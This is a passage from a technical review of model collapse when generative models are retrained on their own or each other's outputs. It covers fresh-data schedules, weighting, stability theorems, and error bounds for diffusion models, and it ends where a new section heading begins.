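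*Model non-collapse* (2025) also goes beyond plain averaging and studies the best loss any estimator could achieve on discrete data, such as word frequencies. Keeping the fresh share above some fixed positive level avoids collapse by every accepted definition. If the share falls to zero, however slowly, a gap opens between the best achievable loss with and without synthetic data, and the paper counts this change in the scaling law as collapse. Estimates under a 1/ln t schedule could therefore converge to the truth and still count as collapsed.

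### Shrinking shares when old data are discarded

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, appears to contradict Turgeman and Tirer. It proves that gradually reducing the share of real data "inevitably fails in the long run" and that, under the Gaussian model, a constant share always performs better than a decaying one if both use the same total amount of real data.

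The most likely explanation is that these theorems assume each round's data replaces the old data. If each round uses a new set of n numbers and the fresh share α_t shrinks slowly, the variance of the fitted mean stays close to σ²/(2nα_t). With a share of 1/t, it grows like tσ²/(3n), a third as fast as with no fresh data. With a share of 1/√t, it grows like √t σ²/(2n). The variance grows without limit under any schedule that falls to zero, because each round adds the same amount of noise while the fresh data removes a shrinking fraction of the accumulated noise.

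Without that noise, a shrinking share can work even when old data is replaced. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* assumes that every model learns its current mixture perfectly and finds that the loop converges if and only if the fresh shares add up to infinity. A share of 1/t meets this condition, but it fails with finite batches of constant size, whether old data is kept or replaced.

Which schedule of fresh data works better can also depend on whether the developer replaces old data or pools it. Suppose two developers each run 100 rounds with 100 numbers per round and use about 1,000 real numbers in total. One keeps the fresh share at 10% after an all-real start, while the other uses only real data for ten rounds and none afterwards. Under replacing, the squared error ends at 0.053 with the constant share and 0.91 with the early burst. Under pooling, it ends at 0.0077 with the constant share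 and 0.0019 with the early burst. The early burst does better under pooling because its real data make up a large part of the pool while it is small and are never discarded, as they are under replacing. The burst is an extreme form of a decaying share, but it shows that a constant share isn't always better when the developer keeps old data.

A developer who must discard old data should therefore add real data at a steady rate. A developer who can keep old data should collect real data early, but collecting it only in an early burst leaves an error that later rounds never remove.

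The conference paper also addresses an older dispute about what drives collapse in the pure loop. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the growing error to drift in the mean. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* finds that drift in the mean and loss of variance contribute equally to the loss of information. Both can be right, because they depend on the measure. For a fitted Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the KL divergence from the real one is

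½ [(μᵢ − μ)²/σ² + σᵢ²/σ² − 1 − ln(σᵢ²/σ²)].

After i rounds of the pure loop, the first term averages i/n. The ratio σᵢ²/σ² averages 1 and cancels the −1. The logarithm falls by about 1/n per round, so the last term adds another i/n. If the developer knew the true variance, only the first i/n would remain, which matches the paper's finding that estimating the variance doubles the rate of degradation. In the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance, by contrast, the contribution of the spread is bounded, so drift in the mean eventually dominates.

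### Weighting fresh and synthetic data

He et al. consider a developer who can tell real data from generated data but can't keep either for later rounds. They cite privacy law as one reason for discarding data, since the California Consumer Privacy Act lets users ask platforms to keep their personal information only for a limited time. Watermarks in generated content could let the developer tell the two kinds of data apart.

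If there are k real numbers for every generated one, so that k = α/(1 − α), the best constant weight on the real data is

w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2.

The squared error of the mean then settles at w*σ²/(αn). One round's real data alone would give an error of σ²/(αn), so adding the generated data multiplies the error by w*. Because w* is always below 1, generated data always help this developer, although a developer with a complete pool of labelled real data would gain nothing from them.

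Ignoring the labels increases the error by a larger factor as the fresh share falls. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, each round has 10 real numbers and 990 generated ones. A plain average gives the real numbers a weight of 1%, and the squared error settles at 0.050. The best weight, 9.6%, reduces the error to 0.0096. For small α, the ratio of the two errors is roughly 1/(2√α), which grows without limit as α approaches 0. He et al. find the same optimal weight for large samples in generalised linear models (a family that includes linear and logistic regression) and in a method that assumes no particular shape for the distribution.

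Any constant weight leaves an error floor. He et al. show that the developer can avoid this floor by choosing the weight according to the planned number of rounds, T, and generating a large synthetic batch each round. The large batch passes the model's mean to the next round with almost no sampling noise, so the model retains information from the discarded data. A weight of about (ln T)/T on the new real data then averages over roughly T/ln T past batches. The squared error after T rounds is of order (ln T)/T, compared with 1/T for a developer who had kept all the real data.

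## Stability conditions and finite-sample bounds for generative models in general

The Gaussian results are exact because a mean and a variance fully describe a Gaussian. No exact formulas exist for a neural network with millions of parameters, so theorists look for conditions that keep the loop near a good model, or for upper bounds on its error. These results can guarantee that a loop is safe, but a loop that doesn't meet their conditions may also be safe.

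### Retraining as a contraction

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, treat one round of retraining as a map from the current parameters θ to the next ones. The next parameters are the θ′ that maximise

E_real[log p_θ′(x)] + λ E_θ[log p_θ′(x)].

The first average runs over real data and the second over samples from the current model, p_θ. λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, so the real share is α = 1/(1 + λ). If there are several local maxima, the map returns the one nearest to θ, as fine-tuning would. Every round reuses the same fixed set of real data, but the main theorem assumes unlimited data, in which case reused and fresh data are equivalent.

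Let θ* be the model in the family that gives real data the highest likelihood. Retraining leaves θ* unchanged at any λ because θ* maximises both averages. It maximises the first by definition, and the second because no distribution gives samples from p_θ* a higher expected log-likelihood than p_θ* itself.

If the loop starts slightly away from θ*, the real data pull it back and the synthetic data hold it where it is. For a model with one parameter, differentiating the condition for a maximum shows that each round multiplies a small displacement by

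κ = (1 − α)B / (αA + (1 − α)B).

Here A is the curvature of the real-data log-likelihood at θ*, meaning how sharply it falls away from its peak. B is the same curvature for samples from p_θ*. If the best model matches the real data distribution exactly, A equals B and κ is 1 − α, as for the Gaussian mean. A map with κ below 1 is a *contraction* with contraction factor κ.

Bertrand and colleagues bound this factor for models with many parameters. They assume that the real-data curvature is at least some c > 0 in every direction, and that the second derivatives of log p_θ(x) change by at most L per unit of distance between data points. The quantity ε is the Wasserstein-1 distance between p_θ* and the real data (like Wasserstein-2, but with plain instead of squared distances). The two curvatures then differ by at most Lε. Writing r = Lε/c for the relative misfit of the best model, the theorem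 guarantees convergence from any start close enough to θ* if

λ(1 + r) < 1/2, or equivalently α > (2 + 2r)/(3 + 2r).

Even with a perfect model family, more than two thirds of the training data must be real. A follow-up, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024), weakens the condition to λ < 1/(2r), still with r below 1.

| Relative misfit r | Real share needed, 2023 theorem | Real share needed, 2024 theorem |
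|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 67% | any above zero |
| 0.05 | above 68% | above 9% |
| 0.1 | above 69% | above 17% |
| 0.5 | above 75% | above 50% |

Both conditions are stricter than local stability requires. In the one-parameter formula, A and B are positive, so κ is below 1 at any α above zero. With many parameters, each eigenvalue of the map's derivative has the form x/(1 + x) for some x ≥ 0, which is also below 1. The 2023 theorem bounds these eigenvalues by an expression of the form x/(1 − x), which is where the two thirds comes from. Under the same idealised assumptions, any fixed real share makes the loop locally stable, even if the best model is poor. Bertrand and colleagues describe their condition as only sufficient, and one of their diffusion models stayed stable on CIFAR-10 with half real data. But they show that some real data is necessary, because the Gaussian loop collapses without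 it.

The share of real data matters more for how far errors build up. In a second theorem, sampling and imperfect training displace the parameters by at most e in each round. The total displacement is then at most e(1 + κ + κ² + …) = e/(1 − κ), plus a term from the initial error that shrinks like κ^t. With κ = 1 − α, the first term is e/α, and the Gaussian loop multiplies a constant bias by the same factor of 1/α. The bound on e falls like 1/√n but also contains √(log t), so the guarantee weakens very slowly with more rounds.

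Large image models violate several of these assumptions. Most large networks contain normalisation layers, and doubling the weights before such a layer leaves the output unchanged. The likelihood is therefore flat in that direction, c is zero, and the distance between two models' parameters is a poor measure of how much their images differ. Diffusion models also minimise a denoising error instead of maximising likelihood, and developers stop training before it reaches an exact optimum. No one knows how close to θ* the first model would have to be.

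Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies maximum likelihood estimation on a growing pool that starts with real data. Under standard regularity conditions, retraining can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. Without those conditions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast, even though the original data stay in the pool and maximum likelihood would recover the true distribution given enough real data.

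*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a minimum rate of human data for categorical distributions, such as a language model's next-word probabilities. It uses the Fisher-Rao metric, a distance designed for probability distributions, because an earlier bound based on Euclidean distance can become vacuous in very high dimensions.

### Recursive stability

Another approach measures how much one real example can affect everything that follows. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, consider two loops whose original real datasets differ in a single example. The generative model is *recursively stable* with parameter γ if the outputs after i rounds never differ by more than γ, whichever example changes. A model that copied one face and amplified it from round to round would have a large γ.

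In their loop, each round mixes a share α of the same original dataset with samples from the latest model. They then train a separate learner, such as a classifier, on the mixture and ask how far its training loss can differ from its loss on real data. Leaving out constants and confidence terms, the bound is

γα log(nα) + 1/√n + β[log n + α√((1 − α)n)] + d(n) [1 − (1 − α)^i]/α.

Here n is the size of the mixed dataset, and β is the most the learner's loss can change when one training example is changed. The quantity d(n) is the error each new generative model adds, measured in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event.

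The last term describes the drift. Its multiplier is close to i, the number of rounds, when α is close to zero, and otherwise levels off at 1/α. At α = 0.1, the multiplier is 4.1 after five rounds and 8.8 after 20, and it never exceeds 10. A constant share of real data therefore keeps the drift term bounded, and the term vanishes with more data if d(n) does. The first term also vanishes if γ falls faster than 1/log n. The architecture affects this bound through γ and d(n), while it affects Bertrand and colleagues' theorem only through the constants c, L and ε.

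For transformers, Fu and colleagues calculate γ explicitly, and the required share of real data is large. It is about 1 − B̃^(−L), where L is here the number of layers and B̃ = (1 + 2B)e^(2B) for attention weights of norm at most B. With six layers, B = 0.01 gives 21% real data and B = 0.1 gives 90%. At B = 1, the formula allows about one synthetic example in 120 million. The required share doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it approaches 1 as layers are added, and a 24-layer transformer with B = 0.1 would need 99.99% real data.

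These figures come from an upper bound, so they don't show that transformers need so much real data. For a loop that keeps all earlier batches, the corresponding bound contains i!, which is 3.6 million by round ten, although the error of pooled Gaussian and linear models stays bounded. The transformer in this analysis is also never retrained. It predicts labels for new inputs from labelled examples in its prompt, and its predictions become examples in the next round. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an image generator that updates its weights. The general bound could, but nobody has calculated γ for a large image model. A small gap between training loss and real loss also doesn't guarantee that either is low.

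### Total-variation bounds for a simple diffusion model

An earlier paper by Shi Fu and others, *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models*, bounds the drift of a diffusion model directly. Mixing in real data multiplies the total variation distance from the real distribution by exactly 1 − α. If each new model is within e of its training mixture, the distance Tᵢ therefore satisfies

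Tᵢ₊₁ ≤ (1 − α)Tᵢ + e,

and can never exceed e/α. The difficult part is to bound e without simply assuming that training works. The paper does so for a score network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights stay at random values while training adjusts only the output layer. Up to constants and logarithms,

e ≲ √d · n^(−1/4) + initialisation error,

for n training samples in d dimensions. The power n^(−1/4) comes from a choice of training time τ. The bound contains one term that grows with training, τ^(3/2)/n, which reflects overfitting, and one that shrinks, 1/√τ. Both equal n^(−1/4) when τ is √n.

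Halving the first term takes 16 times as many samples. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images, √d · n^(−1/4) is about 3.7, while total variation distance can never exceed 1. Without knowing the constants, we can't say exactly how many images would make the bound informative, but if they were all 1, a single round would need more than nine million. At α = 0.1, getting e/α below 1 would take about 90 billion images.

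In the pure loop, the per-round errors add up. To keep the total below some tolerance after i rounds, the paper requires every training set to have at least on the order of (i√d/tolerance)⁴ samples. Planning for ten times as many rounds takes 10,000 times as many samples per round. The paper calls this quartic growth "imperative", but an upper bound on the error can't show that so many samples are necessary. In the Gaussian loop with a known variance, keeping the mean equally accurate over ten times as many rounds takes only ten times as many samples per round.

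A constant share of real data is enough if the developer adds it in every round. If the developer adds real data only in the final round, the bound requires a real share of about (i − 1)/i after i rounds, or 90% after ten.

The same analysis suggests that adding synthetic data to a fixed amount of real data can first hurt and then help. With λ synthetic samples per real one, the main part of the bound is proportional to

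(1 + λ)^(3/4) × [1 − (λ/(1 + λ))^(i+1)].

More synthetic data reduces the sampling error of each round but carries over more of the error from earlier rounds. After ten rounds of retraining, the bound is highest at roughly 18 synthetic samples per real one, where it is about four times its value without synthetic data. It falls back to that value only at about 14,600 synthetic samples per real one.

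It is doubtful that real loops behave this way, because the bound adds the errors of all rounds as if they pointed in the same direction. In the Gaussian loop the errors are independent, and with R fresh real numbers per round and a known variance, the squared error of the mean settles at σ²/(R(2 − α)). As synthetic numbers are added, this falls steadily from σ²/R to half that, with no initial rise. According to the paper itself, Alemohammad and colleagues also found no rise in experiments on more complex data with unbiased sampling. If each round instead adds a constant bias, more synthetic data always increases the error at which the loop settles. A neural network has both kinds of error, so the effect of more synthetic data depends on which dominates.

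Large image models don't fit this theorem's assumptions closely. They train all their layers, and the theorem requires the score to lie in a space of random features, which is unlikely for natural photographs. The theorem also assumes a smooth density, which photographs may not have. Khelifa and colleagues avoid assuming a particular architecture by starting from whatever score error the network makes.

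### A network that loses variance by design

*A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (Cui, Pehlevan and Lu, 2025) calculates what a small network generates, rather than bounding the network's error. The network has two layers and a skip connection, which multiplies the noisy input by a single trainable number b and adds the result to the output. The calculation becomes exact as the dimension and the number of samples go to infinity together, with the number of hidden units fixed.

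The hidden units can learn the shape of the data in only a few directions. In all others, the model generates a plain Gaussian whose width depends on b. After long training with the settings in the paper's main example, b approaches 2Λ/(1 + Λ), where Λ is the average variance of the data per direction. This limit is 1 when Λ is 1 and about 0.18 when Λ is 0.1. Images typically vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most, so Λ is small. A small b narrows the generated distribution in the important directions too.

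Cui and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units on a Gaussian with the same covariance as handwritten sevens. Its output had far less variance than the data. They then trained a second network on that output, and the variance shrank again, leaving no meaningful structure.

Bertrand and colleagues' argument has a weakness when applied to diffusion models. It relies on the fact that maximum likelihood training with unlimited data leaves the best model unchanged, because a model fits its own samples best. But in Cui and colleagues' example, a network trained on the output of an identical network doesn't reproduce the original. The best model is then no longer a fixed point, and even a stable loop can settle on a worse one.

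Cui and colleagues consider only the loop without fresh data, but a simple calculation indicates what adding fresh data would do. Suppose each model gets the mean right but keeps only 80% of the variance of its training data, of which a share α is fresh. The variance then settles at 0.8α/(1 − 0.8(1 − α)) of the true value, which is 67% at α = 0.5 and 29% at α = 0.1. Fresh data prevent total collapse, but the remaining loss of variance, unlike sampling error, doesn't shrink as the training set grows.

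The example gives an exact result rather than a sufficient or necessary condition, but image generators, unlike this network, have many layers, far more hidden units, and training that makes repeated passes over the data. Cui and colleagues suggest fixing b at a larger value as a possible remedy for the loss of variance. That loss is a property of one architecture, and other networks may have different biases.

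### Convergence rates with a contaminated pool

If the developer keeps all earlier data, both the learning method and the fresh share can limit how fast the model improves. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a pool that gains fresh real data and samples from the latest model in every round, with a fixed real share α. They assume that the method's error falls at least like n^(−p) when it trains on n independent samples. After t rounds in the contaminated pool, the error is then at most of order

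t^(−min(p, α)),

with an extra logarithm when p = α.

The exponent α comes from the old errors in the pool. The synthetic part repeats the average error of all earlier models, so if learning were perfect, the error of model t would be at most (1 − α) times the average of the errors before it. A sequence that falls like t^(−α) satisfies this exactly. For the mean of a Gaussian, p is 1/2, and the result matches the exact rate for pooling, where the squared error falls like t^(−min(1, 2α)). So no general theorem under these assumptions could guarantee a faster rate. For any particular model, the result is only an upper bound, whereas Turgeman and Tirer give a necessary and sufficient criterion for Gaussians.

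Contamination does less harm to methods that already learn slowly. If p is 1/4, the rate in the diffusion bound above, any real share over 25% gives the same exponent as a pool of only real data. At α = 0.1, halving the error requires multiplying the number of rounds by 1,024, compared with 16 for an all-real pool. For a method with p = 0.05, a 10% real share would give the same exponent as an all-real pool.

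Wang and colleagues also allow the incoming "real" data to be biased. If the bias never changes, the models converge to the biased distribution. If it fades as t^(−q), the exponent becomes the smallest of p, q and α, so the models can recover from early bias.

The proof requires the rate n^(−p) to hold uniformly for a whole class of distributions, including every mixture of real and generated data that can arise. It also requires a distance, such as Wasserstein-1 or total variation, for which the error of a mixture is at most the weighted average of its parts' errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't directly hold for training objectives based on likelihood, cross-entropy or KL, which include the usual objectives of large generative models.

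They tested the predicted exponents on one-dimensional data for 2,000 rounds and found broad agreement. They also retrained a diffusion model on 300 handwritten digits per round for 300 rounds. FID fell steadily unless the real share was zero. The diffusion experiment is weaker support for the theorem because each round used a new set of images and carried over the network's weights instead of keeping a pool.

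### Several models trained on each other's output

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that a dataset scraped from the web can contain outputs from many companies' generative models. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) extend Bertrand and colleagues' analysis to networks of models that train on each other's outputs. Each model i has its own source of real data and takes a fraction w_ij of its synthetic data from model j. A factor βᵢ measures how strongly errors in the synthetic data affect model i. The network is locally stable if the matrix with entries βᵢw_ij has a spectral radius below 1, which means that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any error to zero.

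In the simplest case, all the models have one parameter, fit the same real data perfectly and use the same real share. Then βᵢ and the spectral radius are both 1 − α, whatever the pattern of connections. If the shares differ, the spectral radius depends on the connections. Suppose one model trains on 50% real data and another on 1%, and each gets all its synthetic data from the other. An error that passes through both models is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.99 over two rounds, or about 0.70 per round. If the second model trained on its own samples instead, the factor would be 0.99 per round, so its partner's real data help stabilise it too.

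A single model with perfect learning returns to its own real distribution, but in a network of models with different real data, that distribution is generally not a fixed point. Suppose many companies train on a common pool of generated images, each with a fresh share α of 10%. If one company's photographs show cats 50% of the time and the average over all companies is 30%, then with perfect learning its model settles at 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 30% = 32%. The differences between models shrink to α times the differences between their real data, so the variance across models falls to α², or 1%, of the variance across their real data. For symmetric networks in general, Wei and colleagues bound this ratio by 1/(1 + λμ₂)², where μ₂ measures how well connected the network is. The common pool has μ₂ = 1.

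They give only a sufficient condition for stability. It applies near a fixed point whose existence they assume, and it carries over the assumption of strict curvature, which large networks violate. They also treat the shares of real data and the connections between generators as constant, while the mix of generators on the web changes as companies release new models.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments with four generators on CIFAR-10, FID rose with the synthetic share in every network they tried. When the models had different classes of real images, denser connections generally made their outputs more alike. Isolated models didn't become more alike, but they attribute the remaining differences between these models to instability. Shorter cycles seemed to reduce degradation on images but could speed it up on simpler artificial data.

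*Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025) studies a network of two different kinds of model, a text model and an image model that evolve together. In a simulation with the text model frozen and 1,000 samples per round, the variety of images for each text fell exponentially, at a rate inversely proportional to the text's frequency. Images for a text with a frequency of 6% lost variety almost six times as fast as those for a text with 34%, because the rarer text received fewer samples per round.

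## From score error to sampling error in one generation

In *Quantifying Error Propagation*, Khelifa and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the divergence between the generated samples and the training mixture, given the score error of a single round. To their knowledge, the lower bound is the first of its kind for diffusion models, with or without retraining.

Let s* be the exact score of the mixture qᵢ and s the score the network has learned. The score error e = s − s* is a vector at each noisy image and noise level. Sampling with s* would produce qᵢ, but sampling with s produces the new model's distribution, p̂ⁱ⁺¹. The score error energy is the squared length of e, summed along a sampling path and averaged over paths. This energy is ε² when the paths are generated with s* and ε̂² when they are generated with s.

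### From a wrong score to a likelihood ratio

Both samplers start from the same noise and take small random steps. From a given image, the ideal sampler's next position follows a Gaussian with variance h in every pixel value, where h is the step size. The learned sampler's next position has the same variance, but its centre lies he away. Each sampler can therefore take any step that the other can, only with a different probability. If the ideal sampler takes a step with noise z, the learned sampler is

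exp(√h e·z − ½h‖e‖²)

times as likely to take the same step. For a single pixel value with e = 0.5, h = 0.01 and z = 1, this ratio is about 1.05.

The ratio for a whole path is the product of the ratios for its steps, so the exponents add up. Their sum is

Z = M − ½⟨M⟩,

where M is the sum of the terms √h e·z and ⟨M⟩ is the sum of the terms h‖e‖². *Girsanov's theorem* extends this to continuous time, where the sums become integrals. The learned sampler is then e^Z times as likely as the ideal one to follow a given path.

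### The upper bound

The KL divergence between the two path distributions is the average of Z over the learned sampler's paths. Each step on these paths includes the extra shift h e, so the ideal sampler would need the noise z + √h e instead of z to make the same step. Putting this into the exponent gives √h e·z + ½h‖e‖² for each step. The first term averages to zero, and the second adds up to ½ε̂² over all steps.

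The developer keeps only the finished image. Throwing away the rest of the path can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so

KL(p̂ⁱ⁺¹ ‖ qᵢ) ≤ ½ ε̂².

This argument is standard in the theory of diffusion models and works for errors of any size. For example, an energy of 0.01 limits the KL divergence to at most 0.005, the same divergence produced by shifting the mean of a normal distribution by a tenth of a standard deviation.

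### Errors that leave no trace

A lower bound is harder to prove because many different paths end at the same image. The density ratio at a finished image x is an average over all of them:

p̂ⁱ⁺¹(x) / qᵢ(x) = average of e^Z over the ideal paths that end at x.

If the learned sampler follows some of these paths more often and others less often, the changes can cancel, so that both samplers produce the same distribution of images.

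Khelifa and colleagues measure how much survives this averaging with the *observability coefficient*,

η = Var(E[M | finished image]) / ε².

The variance of M over ideal paths is exactly ε², so η is the fraction of that variance that the finished image can explain, much like R² in a regression. At η = 0 the finished image carries no information about M, and at η = 1 it determines M completely.

The table shows simple cases that can be worked out exactly. The training mixture is a standard normal distribution (two-dimensional in the last row), sampling covers 4 units of noise time, and every error has an energy of 0.01.

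| Score error | Effect on the finished samples | η | One-round divergence I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push of 0.05 to the right | mean moves by 0.086 | 0.75 | 0.0075 |
| Push of 0.066 to the right in the first half of sampling, then 0.024 to the left | none | 0 | 0 |
| Pull towards the centre, e = −0.05x | variance falls by 9% | 0.48 | 0.0041 |
| Rotation around the centre | none | 0 | 0 |

The push that changes direction depends only on time, and its later part exactly cancels what remains of the earlier part. The pull towards the centre depends on the sample and always acts in the same direction, so its effects accumulate and the final distribution is too narrow.

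Khelifa and colleagues use this contrast as a practical guide. Errors that depend only on time can average out, while errors that depend on the sample typically leave a trace. When they added artificial errors to a CIFAR-10 sampler, the sample-dependent ones were more visible. But the table has exceptions in both directions. A constant push depends on neither the sample nor the time, yet it has the highest η of the four. A rotation depends on the sample but leaves no trace, because turning a round distribution doesn't change it. The paper's worked example excludes rotations by requiring a symmetric matrix, and cancellation over time by requiring that the error never change sign.

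*On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (Horvat and Pfister, 2024) gives an example of a rotational error that moves samples from a stretched Gaussian along ellipses of equal density. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients*, study such errors in general by splitting the score error at each noise level into a gradient field, which moves probability mass, and a circulating remainder, which leaves the density unchanged. For the KL divergence in the opposite direction, they prove an upper bound that contains only the energy of the gradient part. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, no increasing function of the total energy can be a lower bound on any divergence, so a lower bound needs some factor like η.

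The difference can be large. As Khelifa and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, the gradient part of its error fell by about two orders of magnitude. The circulating part rose early, levelled off and eventually made up nearly all of the remaining error. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the gradient part tracked image quality, as measured by FID, better than the total error did. For the smallest of three networks, the rank correlation with FID was 0.97 for the gradient part and 0.76 for the total error. For the largest, the figures were 0.97 and 0.94.

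The definition implies that η can't exceed the gradient part's share of the energy, so η should be small for a network like the one trained on CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with *Quantifying Error Propagation*, which puts η at roughly 0.3 on the same dataset. But the two estimates aren't directly comparable. The estimate of the gradient part is a lower bound, and the estimate of η compares two successive networks because the true score of the images is unknown. The size of η for image models remains uncertain until someone measures both quantities on the same network.

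### Bounds on both sides

For small errors, e^Z is close to 1 + Z, and Z is close to M. The density ratio at a finished image therefore differs from 1 by about the average of M over the paths that end there. The one-round divergence I is the average square of this difference, which is about ηε². Turning this approximation into a theorem requires control of everything it leaves out. Under four assumptions, Khelifa and colleagues prove that

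ηε²/4 − Cε⁴ ≤ I ≤ 4ε² + cε⁴,

where C and c are constants, provided that ε² is at most 1 and at most η/(8C). The lower bound is then at least ηε²/8.

With ε² = 0.01 and η = 0.3, the leading terms of the lower and upper bounds are 0.00075 and 0.04. For a bell curve whose mean has moved, these correspond to shifts of about 0.03 and 0.2 standard deviations. The upper term is 53 times the lower one, but much of this gap comes from the method of proof. Each proof separates the leading term from the corrections by twice using an inequality that loses a factor of two, which divides the leading term by four in the lower bound and multiplies it by four in the upper bound. The upper bound also replaces η with its largest possible value, 1. By the same expansion, I/ε² approaches η as ε² shrinks with η held fixed. In the example, I is therefore approximately 0.003, a shift of about 0.05 standard deviations.

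Thus, by the theorem, halving the energy of the score error roughly halves the one-round divergence, as long as the error is small and η isn't close to zero. A developer can't infer I from the training loss alone, because two networks with the same loss can have very different values of η.

### The four assumptions

Assumption A1 is that the energy along the learned sampler's paths, ε̂², is finite. Assumption A2 is that e^Z averages exactly 1 over ideal paths, as a ratio of two probability densities must. A2 holds if the score error grows at most in proportion to the image's norm, but it could fail if the error grew so fast far from the data that the learned sampler diverged to infinity. These two assumptions are enough for the upper bound on the KL divergence.

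The two-sided result also needs A3 and A4, which keep rare paths from dominating the averages. A3 limits how strongly the learned sampler can favour some paths over others by requiring the average of e^((1+δ)Z) over ideal paths to stay below a fixed constant in every round, for some δ above 1. With δ = 3, this is the average fourth power of the likelihood ratio. A3 holds if the size of the score error is bounded.

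A4 requires the energy to be spread fairly evenly over the paths. It limits a high moment of ⟨M⟩, the energy of a single path, to at most a constant K times the same power of its average, ε². With the paper's example value γ = 3, the average fifth power of ⟨M⟩ can be at most K times the fifth power of ε². If all paths had the same energy, K could be 1. If 1% of the paths had all the energy, for instance because the network was accurate except on one rare subject, K would have to be at least 100 million.

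Both assumptions need to hold only from some round onwards, which allows for a poor start, but the same constants must apply in all later rounds. A model that has begun to drift may not meet this requirement. For example, a loop that gradually loses rare subjects may concentrate its errors on fewer and fewer paths.

### How small the error has to be

These assumptions also determine C, and therefore the largest error the theorem allows. With δ = γ = 3, the paper's explicit formula gives a C of at least about 3, even with the most favourable values of the other constants. For η = 0.3, the condition ε² ≤ η/(8C) then limits the energy to at most about 0.013. The example with ε² = 0.01 just meets this condition, but subtracting Cε⁴ reduces its lower bound from 0.00075 to at most 0.00045. If 1% of the paths carried all the energy, C would exceed 4,000 and the energy limit would fall below 0.00001.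 The approximation I ≈ ηε² may well hold for larger errors than the proof covers, but Khelifa and colleagues leave lower bounds for large errors as an open problem.

An energy of 0.01 is also a demanding target for an image model, because the energy adds up the errors in all pixel values. For 32 by 32 colour images and 4 units of noise time, it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0009 per pixel value, while the score typically has a size of 1 or more. Even an energy of 1, the absolute limit in the theorem, allows an error of only about 0.009.

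To estimate how much training data this takes, Khelifa and colleagues rely on the rate in *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models*. A minimax rate describes the best accuracy that any method can guarantee for every distribution in a class, including the hardest. Here the class contains all distributions whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. For n samples in d dimensions, the accumulated score error is then at most about t₀^(−d/2)/n, up to constants and logarithms. To bring the energy below 1, the developer needs roughly

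n = (1/t₀)^(d/2)

samples, which grows exponentially with the dimension. At t₀ = 0.01 this is 10^d, or a 1 followed by 3,072 zeros for 32 by 32 colour images.

No dataset could meet that requirement, but photographs are far from the hardest case. When Khelifa and colleagues ran the loop on ten-dimensional data, they used 100,000 points per round and t₀ = 0.02, while the formula gives about 310 million points for the same setting. Their data came from a mixture of five broad Gaussians, whose score is much easier to learn than the worst case. We therefore can't use the formula to determine whether a particular network meets the small-error condition.

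Khelifa and colleagues expect that, under suitable assumptions, the relevant dimension for images is much smaller than the number of pixel values, d. If images lie near a surface with d* dimensions, the score error may depend on d* instead of d. This would greatly reduce the number of training images needed, but perhaps not enough. If d* replaced d in the formula, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would be enough at t₀ = 0.01 only if d* were below five, and a d* of ten would require ten billion images.

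In *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026) give some support for replacing d with a smaller number, d*. They prove that, with suitable networks and settings, a diffusion model's Wasserstein error falls roughly like n^(−1/d*), whatever the number of pixel values. They also trained diffusion models on pictures from another generator, letting either 10 or 100 of its 128 input coordinates vary. With 1,000 to 10,000 training pictures, FID was consistently lower for the pictures with 10 free coordinates, and the gap widened slightly as the training set grew.

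This evidence applies only partly to the retraining theorem. Pictures with fewer free coordinates are also less varied, which could lower FID by itself, and each FID value was computed from only 256 generated pictures. More importantly, a small Wasserstein error doesn't guarantee a small score error energy. Slightly blurred copies of the training pictures can be close in Wasserstein distance while their densities, and so their scores, differ greatly.

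A developer may not need a small total energy. If most of a network's error circulates without moving probability mass, the upper bound based on the gradient part can guarantee good samples even when the total energy is large. This upper bound doesn't require the error to be small, but the lower bound does, and its condition is harder to meet in this case because a small η lowers the limit η/(8C).

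### Errors outside the theorem

The analysis leaves out the other sources of sampling error. Khelifa and colleagues remove the effect of early stopping by treating the mixture qᵢ as if it were already the slightly noised distribution at t₀, so their ideal sampler returns exactly qᵢ. In practice, even a perfect score would leave some noise in the images, which affects where the loop settles. This assumption also requires qᵢ to be smooth enough to be a noised version of some other distribution, which a collection of clean photographs is not.

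They also ignore initialisation and discretisation errors, although discretisation can matter a lot when a sampler takes few steps. *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (2026) shows that, for data with d dimensions, any sampler that relies on score estimates needs at least about √d score evaluations in the worst case, up to logarithms, to get even roughly the right distribution. A standard sampler needs at most about d. For 32 by 32 colour images, these figures are about 55 and 3,072 before constants and logarithms.

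Khelifa and colleagues justify the omission by saying that they mainly want a lower bound. But an additional source of error doesn't always make the samples worse. If the finite steps made the distribution slightly too wide and the score error made it slightly too narrow, the two errors could partly cancel. The lower bound therefore applies strictly only to a sampler with infinitely small steps.

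## How errors add up over many generations with a fixed fresh share

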